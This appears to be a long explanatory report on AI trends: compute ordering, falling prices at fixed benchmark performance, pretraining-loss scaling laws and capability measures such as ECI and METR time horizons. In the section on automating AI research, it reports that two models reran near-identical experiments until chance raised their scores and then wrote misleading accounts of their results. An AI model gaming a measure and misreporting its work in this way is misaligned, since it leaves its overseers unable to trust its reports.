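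Anthropic has to order compute before it knows how much it will need. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth make the range of outcomes one to two years out "really, really wide" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, 2026). A business that grows 4% a week is 59 times as large after two years, and one that grows 5% a week is 160 times as large. A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build. If Anthropic orders too little, it can't serve all its customers, and if it orders too much, it could go bankrupt. Because it has signed five-year leases, a fall in revenue would probably show up in its debts well before it slowed the growth of its compute.

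## Does the price of a given level of AI performance fall predictably?

Chip prices and rents matter to the companies that run AI models, but their customers care more about the price of work of a certain standard. Price at fixed performance measures this as the lowest price at which some model reaches a set score on a set test. METR (2026) defines it for a single model as the smallest amount of money needed for the model to reach the target score. A model that can't reach the score at any expense has no price, so a price series for a hard test begins only when a model first reaches the score.

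### Building the series

To build a series, a researcher chooses a test and a score, lists every model that reaches the score with its price and release date, and keeps each model that was cheaper than all earlier ones. Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, did this for six benchmarks. One milestone was 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached that score in March 2023, and these models then set record-low prices for it:

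| Release date | Model | Score | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | 37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | 6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | 0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | 0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. The first and last prices alone imply a fall of 26-fold a year, while Adamczewski's fitted line gives 40-fold. Neither rate fits any particular period well, because the price fell 12-fold in one week of 2024 and then hardly moved between May and December.

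The method also guarantees part of the result, because the lowest price so far cannot rise as long as old models stay on sale at their old prices. Solar module prices could have risen but mostly didn't, so their long decline is better evidence of a regular process.

### Estimates from under 2-fold to 900-fold a year

Across Adamczewski's milestones, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. One of the slowest falls was for the level that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which already cost only $2 per million tokens in March 2023 and cost 7 cents in October 2024. The fastest seems to be for the level that GPT-4o reached on GPQA Diamond, based on four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell 53-fold over those months, which extrapolates to about 900-fold over a full year, though nobody observed a fall that large. Epoch AI, which published the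 study, noted that the fastest drops were all recent and might not persist.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT suspected that competition between sellers explained much of the steepest price declines, so they looked at open models, which any company can download and run. Sellers of the same open model compete with each other, so its lowest price should be close to the cost of running it. The group used 2025 prices for every model, which meant that all of them ran on current hardware and cheaper chips could not contribute to the trend. Within bands of similar test scores, the price of the cheapest open models fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, averaging about 12. A regression that included all the open models and adjusted for their scores gave a factor of only 3 to 4. By November 2025 the group had assembled a larger dataset on the cost of running whole benchmarks, and estimated that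 prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Epoch's most recent estimate is that the price falls 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They measured the cost per question, while the 2025 Epoch study measured the price per token.

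The price per token and the price per answer can move in opposite directions. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, which comes to one cent. A newer model costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses 20,000 tokens on the same question, so its answer costs two cents.

Measuring price per question instead of per token can also make progress look faster. Roodman and Bye estimate that a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), Luna's output costs $1.20 per million tokens, so 0.04 cents buys at most about 330 tokens. At $60 per million, the highest price in Epoch's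 2025 data, 30 cents buys 5,000. Unless the older model's tokens cost more than that, it used at least 15 times as many per question as Luna, a saving that token prices don't capture.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by measuring the whole market for text and code models, whereas the other studies had followed the cheapest models. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed each month for a model of constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale gave declines of between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold a year.

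| Study | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Cheapest model at each milestone, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Open models, per token, all at 2025 prices | Models up to mid-2025 | 3-fold to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold on average |
| Zhu | All models on sale, per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold |

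Zhu's data also allow a rough check on the 2025 milestones. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell only 37% a year over the following eighteen months. Among the top quarter, it fell 57% a year. Extending even the slowest milestone trend, a 9-fold fall each year, would have predicted an annual fall of 89%. The check is rough because Zhu's thresholds cover broad capability, while each milestone covers a single test. It doesn't apply to the 13-fold figure, which concerns the cost per question. Zhu also tried to build a series of that kind, but could not establish whether the price had risen or fallen. Tokens used per task were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and the series covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

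### Steps, and a slowing fall

Sellers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale, so the price of a given level of performance falls mostly when new models are released. In Zhu's data, the posted prices of existing models fell only 7% a year. Half of the total decline in the capability-adjusted price came in February and September 2025. The main new model was DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, in February and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, in September. The capability-adjusted price did not fall at all from January to July 2026, and Zhu warns that the rate of decline can't be used to forecast later months.

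Roodman and Bye's average price decline of 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, combines quite different rates. Prices fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. The rate depended more on how long ago a model first reached a given score. The price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A buyer who applied the 13-fold average to a two-year-old level of performance would therefore expect a price nearly three times too low after one year.

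Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium briefly, until rivals catch up. If so, the rapid early fall in price is partly due to the loss of this premium, and the fall would slow even if engineers kept improving the models at a constant pace.

One case can differ greatly from the average. In Roodman and Bye's science example, the price fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. By their unrounded figures, that is a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, six times the average. A single price cut by OpenAI probably produced much of the gap. The company cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, one day short of eighteen months after the release of the o3 model, which fits the end point of the comparison. At the old price, the fall would have been about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year.

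### Faster than electricity and DNA sequencing

Even the lower estimates for the cheapest models mean prices are falling fast by the standards of other technologies. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of reaching a given score has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These ratios compare logarithmic rates, so they imply that battery prices fell about 13% a year and electricity prices a little under 5%.

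The comparison uses long-run averages, and the 21-fold fall in DNA sequencing costs in 2007–08 was faster than AI's average year. Also, a kilowatt-hour is exactly what a household buys, whereas a benchmark score is a proxy for what customers want from a model. Roodman and Bye describe their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact. Coarser evidence suggests to them that the pace goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Five years is a short record compared with a century of electricity prices, and Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies tend to be more volatile.

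### How much comes from better methods

The MIT group estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance about 3-fold a year. It used open models to limit the effect of competition and removed the fall in hardware prices. Chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, so the combined gain is about 4.5-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold estimate would then leave a factor of nearly three for shrinking margins, tuning to the tests and differences between the two sets of benchmarks.

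Gundlach and colleagues divide the technical gains into two kinds. The first reduces the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that a model uses for each token. Engineers can do this, for example, by training a small model to imitate a larger one, or by building a model from many parts and using only a few at a time. The second makes each parameter cheaper to use, for instance by saving intermediate results that the model would otherwise recalculate.

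The best-known estimate for training is also a gain of about 3-fold a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues gathered results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Their data covered pretraining, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

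In 2025 a similar calculation on newer models produced much larger figures. It used Epoch's estimates of training compute and a general capability index to find the least compute that had been enough to reach each score, just as the price studies record the lowest price. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average. Researchers call this catch-up progress because it concerns how quickly developers can repeat, with less compute, what someone else has already done.

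Critics replied that the method could not be reliable because its estimates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year for neighbouring score levels. They also suspected that a few models trained with far more compute than necessary had inflated the figures, since such models are easy to overtake. Removing two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold, so they explain only a little of the estimated rate. A stronger objection is that newer models often reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores by moving some of the computation from training to use.

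The two sides' forecasts ended up fairly close. The analyst who made the calculation expected about a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold, and the main critic's forecast for one score level implied about 13-fold. Both were well above 3-fold, and neither contradicts Ho's estimate. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leading model's output. Predicting the effect of better methods on the most capable models requires the frontier rate, which is harder to measure because that would require knowing what the old methods could have achieved with today's budgets.

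The NanoGPT speedrun removes several of these difficulties. In this public contest, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a fixed loss on a fixed set of text as quickly as possible. Hardware, margins and later training cannot affect the result. The starting recipe took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 contestants had brought the time below 3 minutes, a 15-fold gain in less than eight months, or about 70-fold over a year at that rate. The record was still above two minutes in October 2025, so the gain over the next nine months was less than 1.5-fold.

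Part of the early gain came from a weak starting point, a plain reproduction of a 2019 model that nobody had tuned for speed. The model is also tiny, and methods that help at this scale may not help a model thousands of times larger. Still, the contest clearly shows the time needed to reach a new target falling very quickly at first and then much more slowly, the same pattern that Roodman and Bye found in prices. A disappearing premium is therefore not the only possible reason for the slowdown, since engineers may also find the easy savings first.

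### Margins, tuning to the test and the best models

Sellers can cut prices without any technical progress. OpenAI attributes Luna's 80% price cut to greater efficiency, but it gives numbers for only two gains. It cut the cost of serving a model by 20% and raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%, which together would lower costs by about 30%. Other improvements, a smaller margin or both must account for the rest. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that developers now have to compete on price, and that Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens, while GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 in March.

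Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, raised the related problem that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss. A constant subsidy would not affect the trend, because it lowers the first price and the last by the same proportion. Only a growing subsidy or a shrinking margin makes prices fall faster, and there is a limit to how much either can contribute. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If a seller's margin dropped from 90% of the price to zero over that time, it would explain a 10-fold fall, and technical progress would still have to cut prices about 6-fold a year. Changes in margins can therefore greatly distort the price fall measured for a single year or model, but they account for less of a long trend.

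Developers may also tune models to well-known tests, or the questions may leak into the training data. A cheap model could then match an older one's score without matching its ability. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that link old and new models on the capability scale. Six of the nine that could be tested worked differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it slowed the estimated fall in price, from 53% a year to 30% with one common correction for measurement error.

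Tuning cannot easily explain the whole decline, because prices also fell quickly for a given rating on Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Developers can tune a model to please these voters, but they have no answer key to train it on. In Epoch's 2025 data, a model with GPT-4's Arena rating cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of more than 500-fold.

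A commenter writing as Mira on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finishing real work will fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, because real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result. For example, if a task costs $1 in AI use and $1 in human checking, making the AI use 13 times cheaper cuts the total by only 46%, from $2 to about $1.08.

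None of these trends applies to a customer who always uses the most capable model. The MIT group found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks had been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a reason to expect each new ability to be expensive to run. Reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer chains of reasoning and more actions well, and the user pays for those extra steps every time.

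In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%, left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged, and offered a faster version of Sol at twice the price. A company that keeps doing the same task with the cheapest model capable of it can expect its cost per task to fall. If it instead moves to the strongest model and harder tasks each year, its bill may rise even as each level of performance gets cheaper.

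## Does pretraining loss follow a law?

Pretraining loss can be measured before a model is finished and priced, and is the first figure to show how spending, chips and better methods have affected the model itself. Developers long kept their loss values secret, but OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how pretraining loss is calculated. A researcher gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The researcher does this for each word after the first, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a model gave 5% to "really", 40% to "like" and 10% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, so the loss is 2.07. A better model that gave 20% to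 "chocolate" and the same probabilities to the other words would have a loss of 1.84.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. The first model's perplexity is about 7.9, so its average uncertainty is about that of a choice among eight equally likely words. The second model's perplexity is 6.3.

Loss also measures compression, because a program can store text in less space by giving shorter codes to the words a model expects. Pachocki treats a good predictor and a good compressor as the same thing. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own computer code, which no model saw in training. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. An ideal compressor using Astra's predictions would therefore store the sample in about 16% less space than one using GPT-4o's.

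### A law in compute

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as a power of the compute used:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute multiplies loss by 2^(−0.05), a cut of 3.4%. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

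loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is a loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the next word after "I really like" could be "chocolate" or "cheese". The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in the same proportion, whereas the 2020 paper had favoured putting most new compute into parameters. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed models several times its size.

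The formula predicts a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla. Compute is proportional to N times D, so doubling both quadruples it, and the predicted loss falls to 1.890. Two more quadruplings lower it to 1.853 and then 1.822. Each step takes four times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by about four-fifths as much. Halving the part of the loss above the floor would take roughly a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

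As with the experience curve, a scaling law produces a steady trend over time only if the quantity it depends on grows steadily. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, and Ho estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result 3-fold a year. Together these make effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result, grow 15-fold a year. If that pace held, the gap between loss and the floor would shrink by a fixed percentage each year, so loss would fall quickly at first and then flatten out. It could fall faster than before only if effective compute grew at a faster rate.

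### The break in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's loss fell faster after February 2026. In Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's two-segment fit to 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, the slope is 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as steep. METR puts the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

A forecaster who extended the old line from February to November would have expected loss to fall by about 0.017. It fell by about 0.117 on the new line. The forecast was off by 0.10, which is four and a half years of progress at the old pace.

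The size of the break depends on how one treats GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Its loss was 0.876, well below that of the models before and after it. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, released fourteen months later, had about the same loss. If we count only the lowest loss so far, as the price studies do with prices, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is still a fourfold speed-up, at the bottom of METR's range, but the change is less sudden.

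Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The change would distort the early part of the line more than the steep part. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was an artefact, since recent models train with more emphasis on code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some reason to doubt this. He measured the loss of open-weight models (which anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three results agreed closely. Those models are not OpenAI's, so his results weaken Ord's objection but don't rule it out.

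### A backlog released at once

One explanation for the break requires no new cause. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the methods its researchers developed in that time were not used in a large model. Greg Brockman described a model internally named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Larger runs followed. Outside estimates put the biggest training runs at three to four months, and gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for one or two such runs. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

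The loss figures fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that the long flat stretch after GPT-4 ended with GPT-5.3. Epoch dates GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, which coincides with METR's trend break.

A rough calculation with the 2020 formula supports this. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to Astra's 0.761 requires about 31 times as much effective compute, while the general trend of 15-fold growth a year would have supplied almost 900 times as much over those two and a half years. So OpenAI's pretraining was far behind the trend, and even the steep fall in loss in 2026 did not close the gap. The fall over the nine months since February corresponds to about 17-fold growth in effective compute, compared with 7.6-fold on the trend. By this estimate, the slow years are harder to explain than the recent fall, because a company that far behind could easily grow at twice the usual pace for a while.

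The exponent comes from models trained on web text six years ago, and the true exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different. But the conclusion still holds with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.15, which is closer to what Hoffmann's team found. The same improvement then needs about 18 times the compute.

### Compute, methods and AI researchers

The backlog account combines more compute with better methods, and OpenAI has not published enough to separate them. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that set new records, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 a year earlier. Kaplan says methods have improved so fast that their progress now outweighs compute. Anthropic still uses enormous amounts of compute, but much of it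 goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data.

Better methods include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the leading public training recipe and the leading public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. Because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At their largest scale, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

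Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, a steady contribution, though lower than Ho's estimate. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, about a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also argue that better recipes mattered mainly by making huge training runs possible, which a measure of compute savings does not capture. If so, fixing the engineering problems of large runs could produce a sudden drop in loss like the one OpenAI had in 2026.

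The remaining explanation is that AI models now speed up the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, which had not seen the method's paper, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

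Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading accounts of the results. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, still fell short of it.

This is indirect evidence on pretraining, because the test concerned post-training. The dates are stronger evidence against AI invention as the cause of the break. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Sol in July, both after the break in February, and neither could invent a competitive method in the autumn.

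AI could still have helped in less inventive ways. Owen and Bye accept that models can already do much of the programming for AI research, build datasets and search for ways to improve a fixed measure. Pretraining loss is such a measure. According to Patel and Han, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly said that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by testing alternatives. So AI may well be adding to the pace without having started it.

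If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the fall would slow again once the backlog runs out. If help from AI explains it, that help would grow as the models improve. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Nine months of data is not enough to tell which account is right.

### Anthropic's curve

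Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because a cause that affected the whole industry should have bent Anthropic's curve too. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the values from Kaplan's charts. Claude 1 scored 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus 0.295 in February 2024, and three successive Sonnet models 0.279 between June 2024 and February 2025. In 2026, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 scored 0.250, Fable 5.1 0.248, Opus 5.5 0.243 and Fable 5.2 0.237. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as *The Epoch Brief* reported two days later, although 机器之心 dates it to September.

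Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A loss per character, for instance, would be several times smaller than a loss per token for the same model and text. These numbers therefore do not mean that Claude predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's models.

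A straight line from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 falls by about 0.021 a year, and none of the models above is more than 0.008 away from it. Mythos Preview, the first of the 2026 models, is within 0.001. The sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in 2026 is therefore hard to see in these models.

The steeper part comes from three models that Anthropic has not released. Their losses were 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. That is a fall of 0.013 in three months, about two and a half times the long-run pace, and it puts the November model about seven months ahead of the long-run trend. But there are no comparable figures for unreleased models in earlier years, and a company's internal models have probably always been ahead of its products. The August model, for example, had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which reached customers three months later.

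Anthropic may have begun to speed up, but by much less than OpenAI. This favours explanations specific to OpenAI, such as the backlog, over causes that would have affected both companies at once.

### How far the new line can run

OpenAI's straight segment cannot continue for long. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from Astra's 0.761 to zero in less than five years, and a loss of zero would require a model that predicted every token with certainty. The decline will stop sooner, at a floor above zero whose value nobody knows. If the floor were 0.6, the line would reach it in about a year. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with using loss as a yardstick.

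The line may be more accurate over a few months. OpenAI also reported a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased model, which METR plotted but did not use in its fit. That loss is 0.029 below Astra's, or about ten weeks of progress at the new rate. If OpenAI releases the model in late January 2027, it will fall almost exactly on the line.

Developers' decisions may change the trend in loss before any technical limit does. Pachocki published the data to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

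A limit would also make loss less reliable, because companies could raise it deliberately. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produced the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to real text containing that letter. An auditor would catch that, but there are subtler methods. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, declines at the end of training. This can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it.

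Even if companies honestly followed a limit, it could lead to another break in the trend. Researchers would keep finding better methods but couldn't fully use them, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that later abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. According to gw, something similar happened by accident at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a correct forecast of loss is only a rough indication of what the finished model can do. The language-model researcher Arkil Patel (2026) describes loss as scaling predictably with compute but only weakly tied to the abilities people care about. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these pairs of values.

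| Model | Date | Loss, on each company's own scale | Anthropic's version of ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
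| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the stronger model. The scores depend a little on who calculates them. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones. Epoch AI's original index gives 128.8 for GPT-4o, 137.6 for GPT-4.5 and 147.1 for o3, which is the same order, and the 90% ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap.

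The size of the drop in loss is not a much better guide to the gain in points. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1, though its loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much.

OpenAI's loss has improved faster since February 2026, but ECI has not accelerated by a similar amount, according to METR. Researchers disagree about why. Before February 2026, OpenAI's loss was flat and most of its progress came from reinforcement learning, so lower loss may have replaced reinforcement learning as the main source of progress.

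Ivanov tried to measure how much capability improves when loss does not. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. The date stands in for everything that improved outside pretraining. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). This was about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved (range 35% to 75%), which was 13.3 points a year.

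Progress from GPT-4o to o3 was much faster, at 22 points in eleven months, partly because o3, unlike GPT-4o, could reason at length before answering. A developer can make that change only once. All of Ivanov's models already reasoned this way, so his figure is probably the better guide to progress after that change.

If the result carried over to the leading companies, freezing loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, particularly under a freeze, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

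## Do overall measures of AI capability follow a trend?

Models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, so forecasters also track ability itself. Epoch AI finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. Two measures are meant to get around this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places many benchmarks on one scale, and METR's time horizon expresses test results as hours of human work.

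### One scale from many benchmarks

ECI borrows item response theory, a method for comparing students who have sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in the usual notation is

expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI score; b is the benchmark's difficulty; and a is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as ability passes b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score σ(0), or 50%.

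WeirdML asks models to write code for odd machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Epoch puts the difficulty of both at 145.4, but the discrimination is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. At 162 the expected ARC-AGI score is already 97%, so a model twelve points stronger can gain at most three percentage points there, while the two models' expected WeirdML scores would still differ clearly.

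Epoch estimates all three quantities together, using only the models' scores. The fit does not use release dates or compute, so it does not force ability to rise smoothly over time.

The fit can link tests of very different difficulty because the sets of models that took them overlap. The GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which is much harder still. Few models get an informative score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, but models of intermediate ability connect the two tests.

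The raw numbers have no meaning, so Epoch sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which came out about fourteen months apart. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so Epoch has to keep finding harder tests for the newest models.

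### Hours of human work

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(a × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the formula behind ECI, except that difficulty is the logarithm of the human working time, whereas ECI infers difficulty from the models' results.

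Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, the logarithms are base 2 and a is 0.6. It should complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate should reach 80% only on tasks of about twelve minutes or less. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do an hour's work. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model runs.

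Epoch AI has collected METR's results up to November 2025. The average score is the model's overall result on the tasks.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Uncertainty range | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds | 10% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes | 36% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes | 56% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes | 65% |
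| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 75% |

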